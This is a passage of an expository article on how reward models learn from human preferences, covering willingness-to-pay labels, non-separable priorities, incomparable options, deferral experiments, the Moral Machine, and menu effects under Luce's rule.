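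where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The rewards are unique apart from a single unit for all prompts and a separate zero for each prompt. The zeros do not affect which model is better. Preferences between models therefore determine everything that the sum over prompts needs.

A developer could measure the relative size of two gains by asking a labeler to make binary choices between models that sometimes give the worse response. Suppose one model always gives the better response to the second prompt but never to the first. Another gives the better response to the first prompt with probability p but never to the second. If the labeler finds the models equally good when p is 0.05, the gain on the first prompt is worth 20 times as much as the gain on the second.

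Comparing models that differ on thousands of prompts is much harder. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two commercial chatbots. Models that differ on only two or three prompts are easier to compare, but a developer would need many such comparisons to connect all the prompts, and would have to generalize to new prompts.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and a data set from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers reported that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model they trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

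A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the responses to each prompt, stated what they would pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. The method based on payments selected the preferred model 90.27 percent of the time in 401 trials, compared with 83.29 percent for direct preference optimization, which used only the choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where the payment method was right 92 percent of the time and the other method 33 percent. (Ties between models counted as correct for both.)

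This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs between prompts. However, labelers had already given an amount for each improvement before choosing a model, which may have encouraged them to choose by adding the amounts. Adding is also easy with only three prompts. The experiment does not show whether people would judge a model by a sum if it answered thousands of prompts.

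The researchers also trained full language models on both kinds of data. On held-out pairs, the two models favored the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 percent of the time for the model trained with payments and 51.1 percent for the one trained without. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger payments, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained with payments did worse, at 55.6 percent compared with 66.7 percent. One would expect this pattern if payments directed training toward improvements that labelers considered important.

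Treating payments as differences in value assumes that value is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $10 is twice as large as one worth $5. A developer can partly test this, as with slider positions, by checking whether the amounts for two successive improvements add up to the amount for both together. Even if they do, the amounts measure value only if each extra dollar matters equally to the labeler.

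Money also matters more to some people than to others. To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Their uniqueness theorem allows this for one person, since changing the unit of all that person's rewards doesn't change their preferences. It doesn't show that one standard deviation is the same strength of preference for different people. After this division, someone who cares intensely about many responses and someone who cares little about any of them have the same spread.

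The labelers stated amounts but never paid them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments were fairly similar. If people overstated every amount by the same proportion, only the unit would change. But the weights would be wrong if people exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, for example because offering a large sum to correct medical advice sounds responsible. In a separate check, labelers agreed with one another about 67 percent of the time, so the amounts probably contain a lot of noise or reflect real differences between people.

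### Wishes about the whole rule

The sum over prompts also cannot represent some reasonable wishes about how a model treats related cases. Suppose a model assesses two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A person who wants both applicants to receive the same decision, and doesn't mind which, finds approving both as good as rejecting both, and prefers either outcome to approving either applicant alone.

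Adding a separate reward for each decision cannot produce these preferences. Suppose approving the first application adds u and approving the second adds v. The person considers approving both as good as rejecting both, so u + v must be zero. They also consider approving only the first as good as approving only the second, so u must equal v. Both u and v must then be zero, which gives all four combinations of decisions the same total reward, although the person prefers equal treatment.

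In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what happens when people with such wishes answer questions about one case at a time. They define a decision rule as anything that gives an output for every case, such as a language model, where the cases are prompts. In their theory, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting family members, or sharing harm proportionally between groups. Each priority has a weight and ranks whole rules.

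To answer a question about one case, the person has to consider what the rule does in all the others. A priority is perfectly separable if one output's advantage over another in a given case is the same whatever the rule does in the other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and similar models correspond exactly to the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided.

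Proportionality is not separable, because the best choice for one decision depends on the others. Suppose a rule sends each of two equal shipments of medicine to either the north or the south hospital, and a person wants each hospital to receive half. They want the first shipment to go to whichever hospital doesn't get the second, and this preference is equally strong in either case. If the developer asks only where the first shipment should go, the preferences for north and south cancel. The same happens if the developer asks only about the second.

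Now suppose the person gives a weight of 0.9 to proportionality and 0.1 to helping the north hospital, which treats their family. Flanigan and Si score proportionality by squaring the difference between each hospital's actual and ideal share, adding the squares and negating the sum. The score for the family priority is the share of shipments that go north.

| First shipment, second shipment | Proportionality | Family | Weighted total |
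|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | −0.5 | 1 | −0.35 |
| North, south | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| South, north | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| South, south | −0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |

Proportionality cancels in each separate question, so the family priority determines the answers and the person tends to choose north both times. A Bradley–Terry model fits these answers perfectly and ranks sending everything north highest, although this person much prefers to split the shipments.

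The proof covers any priority for which half of the possible rules elsewhere favor the first output and the other half favor the second by the same margin. Any method of combining the rules that treats them all alike then supports both outputs equally, so removing the priority can change only how consistent the answers are overall. Choice frequencies are compatible with any weight on that priority from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They can fail to reveal equal treatment and certain forms of egalitarianism for the same reason.

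If the cancellation is not exact, the answers can mislead in a different way. Suppose the person cares only about proportionality but wants 55 percent of the medicine to go north. Splitting the shipments scores −0.005, sending both north scores −0.405, and sending both south scores −0.605. If the second shipment goes south, sending the first one north improves the score by 0.6. If the second goes north, sending the first one south improves it by 0.4. A person who averages over the two possibilities favors north for each shipment, so a model fitted to the answers again sends both north, and the south hospital gets nothing instead of the 45 percent the person wanted it to have.

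These results depend on how people handle uncertainty about the rest of the rule. Flanigan and Si assume that people treat no particular rule as special. A real person might instead assume that current practice will continue, or remember sending the first shipment north and choose south for the second. Their wish for proportionality would then affect their answers, but a developer who fitted a separate score to each case could mistake this effect for inconsistency.

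A developer can check for such wishes by asking the same question several times, each time specifying different decisions in the other cases. If the person sends the first shipment north when the second goes south, and south when the second goes north, their preferences are not separable. The developer can also ask for a binary comparison between complete rules, such as splitting the shipments or sending both north, which reveals the priority that the separate questions missed.

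Comparing complete rules becomes impractical when there are many cases. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities directly, then using those descriptions to interpret their answers about individual cases. This could help when a priority has some effect on the answers. When its effect cancels out completely, the developer also needs another way to learn its weight, such as asking people to choose between two small rules that differ in how they treat related cases.

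## Incomparable options

When a person's priorities favor different options, the person may judge that neither option is better without judging them equally good. Suppose someone has to choose between a career in law, which offers more security, and one in music, which offers more creative work. After long thought, they consider neither career better. A forced choice would still record one of them as better.

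### Four states and two answers

The relation "at least as good as" allows four states for any two options:

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | State |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better |
| No | Yes | B is better |
| Yes | Yes | Equally good |
| No | No | Incomparable |

Completeness rules out the last row, and a forced choice can record only the first two.

Asking more people the same question doesn't solve this problem. If half choose A, everyone may find the options incomparable and pick at random, or half may firmly prefer A and half B. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that overall choice shares can reveal how common each type of chooser is only if every type can be paired with a different option that it sometimes chooses. Here there are three types (people who always choose A, people who always choose B and people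 who may choose either) but only two options, so choice shares can't reveal how common each type is, however many people are asked.

A person who must repeatedly choose between the same two incomparable options may choose differently each time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that this makes the person appear irrational to a system that learns from those choices. A Bradley–Terry model treats the reversals as noise and gives the two options similar scores.

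### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use small improvements to argue that two options can be unequal in value even when neither is better. Suppose the law career now pays $500 a year more. The improved law career is better than the original, so if the original were exactly as good as the music career, the improved one would also be better than the music career. Yet many people who were torn between the careers would still be torn. If they are right that the improved law career is not better than the music career, the original careers were not equally good.

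No utility function can represent these judgments. If law scores higher than music, law is better, and if it scores lower, music is better. If the scores are equal, the improved law career scores higher than music. Each possibility contradicts one of the person's judgments.

A large enough raise might make law the better career, and a large enough pay cut might make it the worse one. There is a range of salaries in between at which neither career is better. If the careers could always be ranked or tied, there would be only one such salary.

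### Parity, vagueness and uncertainty

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but argues that the careers are still comparable because they are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She starts with a law career that is clearly worse than music and improves it in small steps until it matches the one on offer. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so the final law career must still be comparable with music. Critics object that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does.

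John Broome, another philosopher, attributes the pattern to vagueness. On his view, "better than" has blurred boundaries, as "bald" does, and at some salaries it is neither true nor false that law is better than music. The alternative is a range of salaries at which law is definitely neither better nor worse than music. The edges of that range would presumably be blurred. At the upper edge, it would be false that music is better than law but indeterminate whether law is better than music. Broome argues that this asymmetry would be enough to make law better, so the case could not be indeterminate. He concludes that if the edges are blurred, vagueness accounts for the whole range. Some philosophers deny that the asymmetry would make law better.

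The third account is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, but the person doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins still can't tell after a coin is added to one of them. Similarly, a $500 raise may not tell the person which career is better. Chang responds that a person may find that neither a coffee nor a tea tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is harder to claim that this person is missing a fact, though people can be unsure even of their own tastes.

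All three accounts fit the same forced choices, but they differ on what more information would do. If the person is merely uncertain, enough information should lead to a firm preference or a tie. If the options are on a par or the comparison is vague, the person may remain undecided even when they know everything relevant. A developer could give undecided labelers more time or expert help and see how many reach a stable preference.

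### Utility functions that must agree

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that does not assume completeness. He showed that, under the remaining conditions, a single utility function can give the preferred option a higher number whenever a person has a preference. However, the function also gives numbers to incomparable options, so a higher number does not imply a preference.

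Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. If preferences over lotteries are transitive, independent and continuous in a suitable sense, there is a set U such that

$$p\succeq q\quad\text{exactly when}\quad E_p[u]\ge E_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U,$$

where $E_p[u]$ is the average of u under lottery p. If some functions favor p and others favor q, the lotteries are incomparable. If all the functions give a tie, the lotteries are equally good. When one function is enough, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The set is not unique, because adding the average of two of its functions changes no preference.

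For example, suppose an option (a, b) contains an amount a of one good and b of another, and each utility function has the form

$$u_w(a,b)=wa+(1-w)b,$$

with w anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. When w is 0.6, (1, 0) beats (0, 1), and when w is 0.4, it loses, so the two are incomparable. For (a, 0) to beat (0, 1) at every weight, it must win even when w is 0.4, which requires a to exceed 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. It loses at every weight when a is below 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Between these limits, neither option is better. On Broome's account, each weight can stand for one acceptable way of making "better than" precise.

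A person who finds some options incomparable would disrupt the matching procedure of conjoint measurement. The developer would look for the exact amount at which the person's preference switches from one option to the other, but would find a range instead, so there would be no equal steps to count.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that representing preferences by a utility function neglects the possibility that a person's values are incommensurable. They conclude that reward learning is unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. The alternatives they propose include utilities that are lists or intervals of numbers.

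The small-improvement argument supports the claim that a single number per option can't represent incomparability. But options can be comparable even when the values involved have no natural common unit. The labeler in the earlier example made exact trade-offs between accuracy and kindness, which created a common unit. How often people can do this is an empirical question.

A single score can also be harmless when the only task is to pick an acceptable response. If the score follows every preference the person has, as Aumann's function does, the person will never prefer another available response to the highest-scoring one. The score becomes dangerous when the developer treats an arbitrary choice between incomparable responses as the person's considered judgment. An assistant might then choose between two medical treatments for a user when it should have explained the trade-off and asked.

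### Telling indecision from indifference

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how choices can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Equally good options are interchangeable, so a person who prefers something to one of them must also prefer it to the other. Someone who prefers the improved law career to the original but not to music is therefore not indifferent between the original law career and music.

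This test requires knowing every option the person would be willing to choose from a set, but a forced choice records only one. A developer could repeat each binary comparison and count an option as acceptable if the person sometimes chooses it. However, mistaken choices would make some unacceptable options look acceptable.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes another test, by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer. Participants could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash, with slightly larger prizes, or wait a week and choose between the original two. Someone who found the lottery and the cash equally good should have committed, because either improved option would be better than both originals. Waiting meant giving up the improvement, so the researchers interpreted it as a sign of indecision. But someone who expected to know their preference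 better in a week might also have waited, so the test does not rule out uncertainty.

### Traces in binary choices

Forced choices can hint at incomparability if the developer compares the right options. Suppose a person uses the formula above, but with a new weight w drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 for each choice. They choose (1, 0) over (0, 1) when w > 1 − w, which happens 50 percent of the time. They choose (1.1, 0) over (0, 1) when 1.1w > 1 − w, or when w is above about 0.476, which happens 52.4 percent of the time. Yet they always choose (1.1, 0) over (1, 0), because more of the first good is better at every positive weight.

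These frequencies violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require (1.1, 0) to be chosen over (0, 1) every time. If the person had found the original options equally good and made no errors, they would always have chosen the improved option.

The violation disappears if the developer only compares options that contain different goods. The person chooses (a, 0) over (0, b) with probability

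$$P=\frac{a}{a+b},$$

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of ln a and ln b. A data set made up entirely of these comparisons would fit the model perfectly, however many options it contained. To find the violation, the developer must also compare two amounts of the same good. For (1.1, 0) against (1, 0), the fitted model predicts 52.4 percent, but the person chooses the larger amount every time.

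Even then, options that are hard to judge would look the same. Suppose another person values (1, 0) and (0, 1) at exactly 1 and (1.1, 0) at 1.1. They can always tell that 1.1 is more than 1 of the same good, but when they compare different goods, their judgment of the difference in value has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.67. They produce the same three frequencies, although their preferences are complete. A group of people would also produce these frequencies if each person had a fixed weight and the weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

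Better information could help separate the first two explanations. If the options are hard to judge, reducing the noise should raise the 52.4 percent toward 100. If they are incomparable, the frequency may stay near 50 percent, though thinking longer could lead the person to settle on a weight.

### Freedom to defer

A more direct approach is to let people decline to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed participants all 26 sets of two or more that can be drawn from five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every set. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now."

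At the end, the researchers picked one set at random for each participant and asked them to make a final choice from it. One participant in four received the chosen headset. Deferring cost those winners £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second, and changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. This gave participants a reason to choose immediately if they had a preference, and to defer if they expected to change their minds.

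Of the 154 participants who could defer, about 35 percent did so at least once. For 71 percent of the 154, the choices they did make were consistent with a single ranking, compared with 57 percent of the 128 participants who had to choose every time. The difference was statistically significant only in the combined data from the experiments.

Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Someone who defers every time is automatically consistent. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same sets. The adjusted figures were 61 percent for the group that could defer and 57 percent for the other, a much smaller difference.

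Among the third of participants who scored as most indecisive on a personality questionnaire, 78 percent were consistent when they could defer and 47 percent when they could not. For the most decisive third, the figures were 72 and 70 percent. These results further support the idea that forced choice makes undecided people contradict themselves, although indecisive people may also have gained more from making fewer choices. In a third experiment, with lotteries, consistency did not differ overall between the groups.

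They also tested a model in which a person chooses when one option is better than all the others in the set and otherwise defers. For 81 percent of the people who deferred, this model fitted better than one with complete preferences. The second model is easy to beat, though, because it counts every deferral as an error. Stronger evidence is that the first model fitted 30 percent of these people perfectly. One participant, for instance, preferred each of two headsets to the same two others but deferred when asked to choose between the first two. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot establish that a person's preferences are incomplete.

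### Conflict and indifference

"Undecided" can describe two different states. Flanigan and Si contrast a choice between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers, where strong priorities conflict, with a choice between letting a trolley hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, where nothing important is at stake.

Their model of priorities keeps the weighted evidence for each option separate. If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is above the threshold but the difference between the two sides is less than a set fraction of the total, the person is conflicted. Suppose that fraction is 0.25 and both sides have evidence of 0.45. Raising one side to 0.50 creates a difference of 0.05, well below a quarter of the new total, so a small improvement does not resolve the conflict.

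The model would misclassify some ties as conflicts. A labeler who is willing to trade a large gain in accuracy for an equally valuable gain in kindness also has strong, balanced evidence on both sides.

Flanigan and Si used simulations to find out how much "undecided" answers help a developer to learn a person's weights on five priorities. An algorithm picked each question to be as informative as possible. They measured error by adding up the absolute differences between the true and estimated weights, so the largest possible error was 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

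| Answers used | Error after 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Preference, conflict or indifference | 0.014 |
| Forced choice | 0.16 |
| Preferences only, discarding undecided answers | 0.34 |

With the fuller set of answers, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while forced choice had not reached that level after 100. A single "undecided" answer that covered both conflict and indifference worked almost as well as two separate ones.

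An example with two qualities shows where some of this gain comes from. Suppose a labeler puts weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on kindness, and the developer wants to know w. One response is better by 0.5 on accuracy and the other by 0.5 on kindness. If the labeler makes no errors, a forced choice reveals only whether w is above or below 0.5. With both thresholds at 0.4, the labeler is undecided when w is between 0.3 and 0.7, so their answer places w in one of three ranges instead of two.

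The simulations' assumptions also favored the fuller set of answers. Simulated people reported indifference without random error, which gave the algorithm unusually reliable information about the weights, and they never said "undecided" out of laziness. But the forced-choice condition was also idealized, because it assumed that people resolved every conflict exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

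Flanigan and Si examined other ways people might resolve conflicts, with both thresholds at 0.25. Some simulated people tossed a coin, some followed their most important decisive priority, and some favored the option most similar to themselves. The errors in the estimated weights averaged 14 to 24 percent of the maximum. The resulting decisions lost only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the available value on average, but the worst single decisions lost 17 to 39 percent of the largest possible loss. A developer who tests only average performance could therefore miss serious mistakes.

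### A model with four answers

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose comparison-based reinforcement learning, in which a person compares two trajectories and may answer "better," "worse," "equal" or "incomparable." They model each trajectory as having a separate utility for each objective, such as speed and safety, and assume that the person answers "incomparable" more often when one trajectory has higher utility for some objectives and lower utility for others.

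With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first trajectory's advantages in speed and safety. Each answer has a score:

$$h_{\text{better}}=\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},\quad h_{\text{worse}}=-\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},\quad h_{\text{equal}}=\alpha,\quad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\frac{\gamma|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt2}+\beta.$$

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four answers. The constants α and β set the person's general tendency to answer "equal" or "incomparable," and γ sets their sensitivity to conflict. The table gives an example with α = 1, β = 0 and γ/√2 = 0.4.

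| Advantage in speed, safety | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 0, 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| 4, −4 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 83.9% |

If the person could answer only "better" or "worse," the last two rows would both give an even split.

The additional answers make the model harder to fit. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), any minimum is the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no sensible model of the four answers has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every answer. In the example, "incomparable" is likely when the advantages are (4, −4) or (−4, 4) but unlikely at (0, 0), halfway between them. The loss for that answer is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, so it is not convex, and training can settle on a worse solution. The team found an efficient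 way to reach the best solution for two objectives but not for three.

They also determined what perfect data would identify, assuming that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. Such data would identify the sum of a trajectory's utilities. With two objectives, it would also identify the pattern of conflict between them, except for its scale and which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers, because the model uses only the sum and spread of the advantages. "Incomparable" answers can thus show that objectives conflict without revealing what the objectives are.

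### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The two outcomes in each question differed in features such as the number, age, sex and social status of the victims. The researchers used conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much each feature affects choices on average (it does not test the axioms of conjoint measurement). They reported that participants, on average, preferred to save women over men, young people over old, and people of high status over people of low status.

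Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar questions about one feature at a time. Some had to choose which group the car should save, while others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent chose to save women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced choices would have scored saving women about 2 points higher than saving men, even though almost nobody wanted cars to take sex into account.

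People who chose the third answer, which was not "undecided," may have clearly preferred a rule that ignores sex, and a forced choice about one accident gave them no way to say so. Paulo and Bigman later pointed out that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and proposed asking about impartiality instead.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who had run the Moral Machine, objected to the wording because the first two answers mentioned killing one group, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. In a second study, Bigman and Gray changed the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore sex.

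Awad and colleagues also reported data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common position for sex and fitness, but users still favored saving younger people and larger groups. Social status was the only feature for which the slider results clearly differed from the forced choices. Users had favored high-status people in the accidents but wanted equal treatment when asked directly. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have brought the two sets of results closer together. Even so, the results suggest that adding equal treatment as a third answer changes some conclusions much more than others.

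### Undecided answers and effort

People may also answer "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. Flanigan and Si raise this objection to their own simulations, and the headset experiments give it some support. In the first experiment, 58 participants deferred at least once when only one headset was on offer, so incomparability can't explain those deferrals. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis, which kept 86 participants who had the option to defer.

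Having to choose may also help people form preferences. Among participants who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 percent with each new set of headsets. Those who could defer showed no clear improvement. When the researchers excluded the first five decisions, the gap in consistency between the groups shrank from 14 percentage points to 8.

The objection also applies to AI labelers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four language models on sets of stated preferences that left some pairs of options unranked. When the models could answer "not enough information", Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized more of the unranked pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave that answer for pairs that the stated preferences did rank.

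Labelers can still avoid effort when forced to choose. One who doesn't want to think can click at random or always pick the longer response, and the data set will contain a preference anyway. An "undecided" option makes at least some of this behavior visible.

A developer can discourage overuse of "undecided" by attaching a small cost to it, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues did, and can check for overuse by including pairs in which one response is clearly better. Someone who often answers "undecided" when the only difference is an obvious factual error is probably avoiding effort. Someone who decides easily on those pairs, but stays undecided between a plain answer and a gentle one even after a small improvement to either, is more likely to find them incomparable or hard to judge.

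## Dependence on context

A labeler who prefers the plain answer about the mole to the gentle one may switch when a third answer is added, or when the instructions mention a frightened user. Three kinds of context can affect a choice. The first is the menu, which is the full set of options. The second is the pair, because an option's rival affects which of the option's qualities stand out. The third is the setting, which includes everything else, such as the order of presentation, the wording of the question and the user's situation. Binary comparisons cannot show menu effects, and they give ambiguous evidence about the effects of the pair. They reveal the effects of the setting only if the developer records the setting and varies it.

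### What a third option can do

Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth describe three menu effects in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, using bicycles that differ in weight and price. Bike A is light and expensive, and bike B is heavier and cheaper. A third bike can shift choices from A toward B in three ways. In the similarity effect, the third bike closely resembles A without being clearly better or worse, so it takes most of its buyers from A. In the attraction effect, it is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A, which makes B look good by comparison. In the compromise effect, it is even heavier and cheaper than B, which makes B the middle option.

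*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated the attraction effect with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The researchers added a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, making it worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second. Students chose the decoys only about 2 percent of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to help in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 percentage points on average. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

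These gains violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never increases the share of people who choose another. Any group of people with fixed rankings satisfies regularity, because someone who picks an option from a larger set ranks it above the others and would still pick it if some of them were removed. A violation is therefore evidence that the added option changed some people's choices between the original options, and perhaps their preferences.

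Later evidence is mixed. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36 percent of participants chose a nice pen over $6. When a plain pen was also available, only 2 percent took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46 percent. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylized options, and could not replicate any of them. In one of their tests, people chose between pictures of an apple and an orange, and adding a moldy apple did not make the good apple more popular.

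Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three effects reliably changed the ratio between the original options' shares, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised any option's total share. Fixed rankings cannot explain a rise in an option's total share, but they can explain a change in the ratio if the new option takes more choices from one of the original options than from the other.

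The effects also depend on presentation. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found a robust attraction effect in choices between apartments, but its strength varied with the order of the options and with whether people saw numbers or graphs. Spektor and colleagues report that showing the options in the columns of a table instead of the rows can reverse the compromise effect and nearly eliminate the attraction effect. A decoy should be clearly worse than one option but not the other, and Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, attribute some of the failures to find the attraction effect to decoys that did not meet this condition. They found the effect with star shapes that met it, but not with rectangles in the same triangular layout.

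The effect also varies between individuals. In *Attraction to similar options*, participants chose the favored option 52 percent of the time on average, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Only 7 of the 38 participants showed a statistically clear effect, and for two of them it went in the opposite direction. Chatbot responses are long texts without numerical ratings, so a developer has little reason to expect effects as large as those in the beer experiment.

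### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce extended the Bradley–Terry formula to larger sets in 1959, five years before his work with Tukey on conjoint measurement. Under his rule, the probability of choosing A from a set S is

$$P(A\text{ from }S)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{\sum_{x\in S}e^{r_x}}.$$

The ratio of A's probability to B's is $e^{r_A-r_B}$, whatever else the set contains. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

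A standard counterexample goes back to Debreu. Half of a town's commuters prefer to drive and half prefer the bus, and nobody cares what color the bus is. Given a car and a bus of either color, they split evenly. Given only a red bus and a blue bus, they all pick at random. In every pair, each option is therefore chosen 50 percent of the time, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with three equal scores. The table shows what happens when all three are available.

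| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The commuters | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Luce's rule predicts that buses will take two thirds of all trips once some of them are painted blue, but a new colour gives drivers no reason to leave their cars at home. In another town, where the three options differ in ways that matter to travellers, an equal split could be correct. The pairwise frequencies would be the same in both towns, so no number of additional binary comparisons could distinguish them.

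No commuter's preferences changed with the menu. The ratio of car commuters to red bus riders rose from 1 to 2 only because the blue bus took riders from the red one. A failure of independence in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that individuals' preferences depend on the menu, while a failure of regularity is much stronger evidence.

Binary comparisons can sometimes rule out independence but can never confirm it. Suppose the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B, 7.4 to 1 for B over C and 1.5 to 1 for A over C, as in Xing's example of a reversed ranking. If independence held, people choosing from all three would pick A 1.5 times as often as B and B 7.4 times as often as C, so they would pick A about 11 times as often as C. But independence also requires this last ratio to be 1.5. Any cycle in the log odds produces such a contradiction. Without a cycle, independence may hold or fail, because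 no comparison in the data includes a third option.

### Larger sets in reward learning

This gap does little harm as long as developers collect choices between two options and use the scores to predict choices of the same kind. It can cause problems when labelers pick a favorite from a larger set and the developer fits the scores with Luce's rule, as *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows.

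In their simplest example, 60 percent of people prefer one kind of response and 40 percent prefer another. A set contains two responses of the more popular kind and one of the other. People who prefer the more popular kind split evenly between its two versions, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. Luce's rule then gives the less popular kind of response the highest score, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the set had contained one response of each kind, the more popular one would have scored higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

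When all responses of the same kind share one score, the kind most people prefer scores higher only if people choose it more often than its average share of the responses on offer. This average covers only sets that contain both kinds, since the others provide no information about which is better. In pairs, the share is always one half, so the majority wins. But suppose the starting model writes the preferred kind 80 percent of the time and labelers see four responses at once. That kind then makes up about 66 percent of the responses in mixed sets, so it scores lower if only 60 percent of people choose it. Training would move the model toward the kind most people like less, because the starting model already wrote the preferred kind so often.

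Xu and colleagues found the same reversal with a neural network. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more information. Simulated labelers chose a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time, both from pairs and from sets of four that contained three GPT-4 responses. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted the preferred response in about 70 percent of test pairs. One trained on 800 sets of four predicted it in less than half. The rule above implies this result, because GPT-4 wrote 75 percent of the responses in each set of four but was chosen only about 70 percent of the time. The experiment used a single prompt and no human labelers, but the arithmetic does not depend on the prompt or on who does the labeling.

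Some methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, so that the model produces each kind of response as often as people prefer it. Suppose there are 10 ways to write the popular response and 100 ways to write the other. If people prefer the popular response 60 to 40, each popular version becomes 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. The 10 popular versions then have a total weight of 15, against 100 for the others, so the model writes the popular kind only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this error to favor long responses, because they have more equivalent wordings than short ones.

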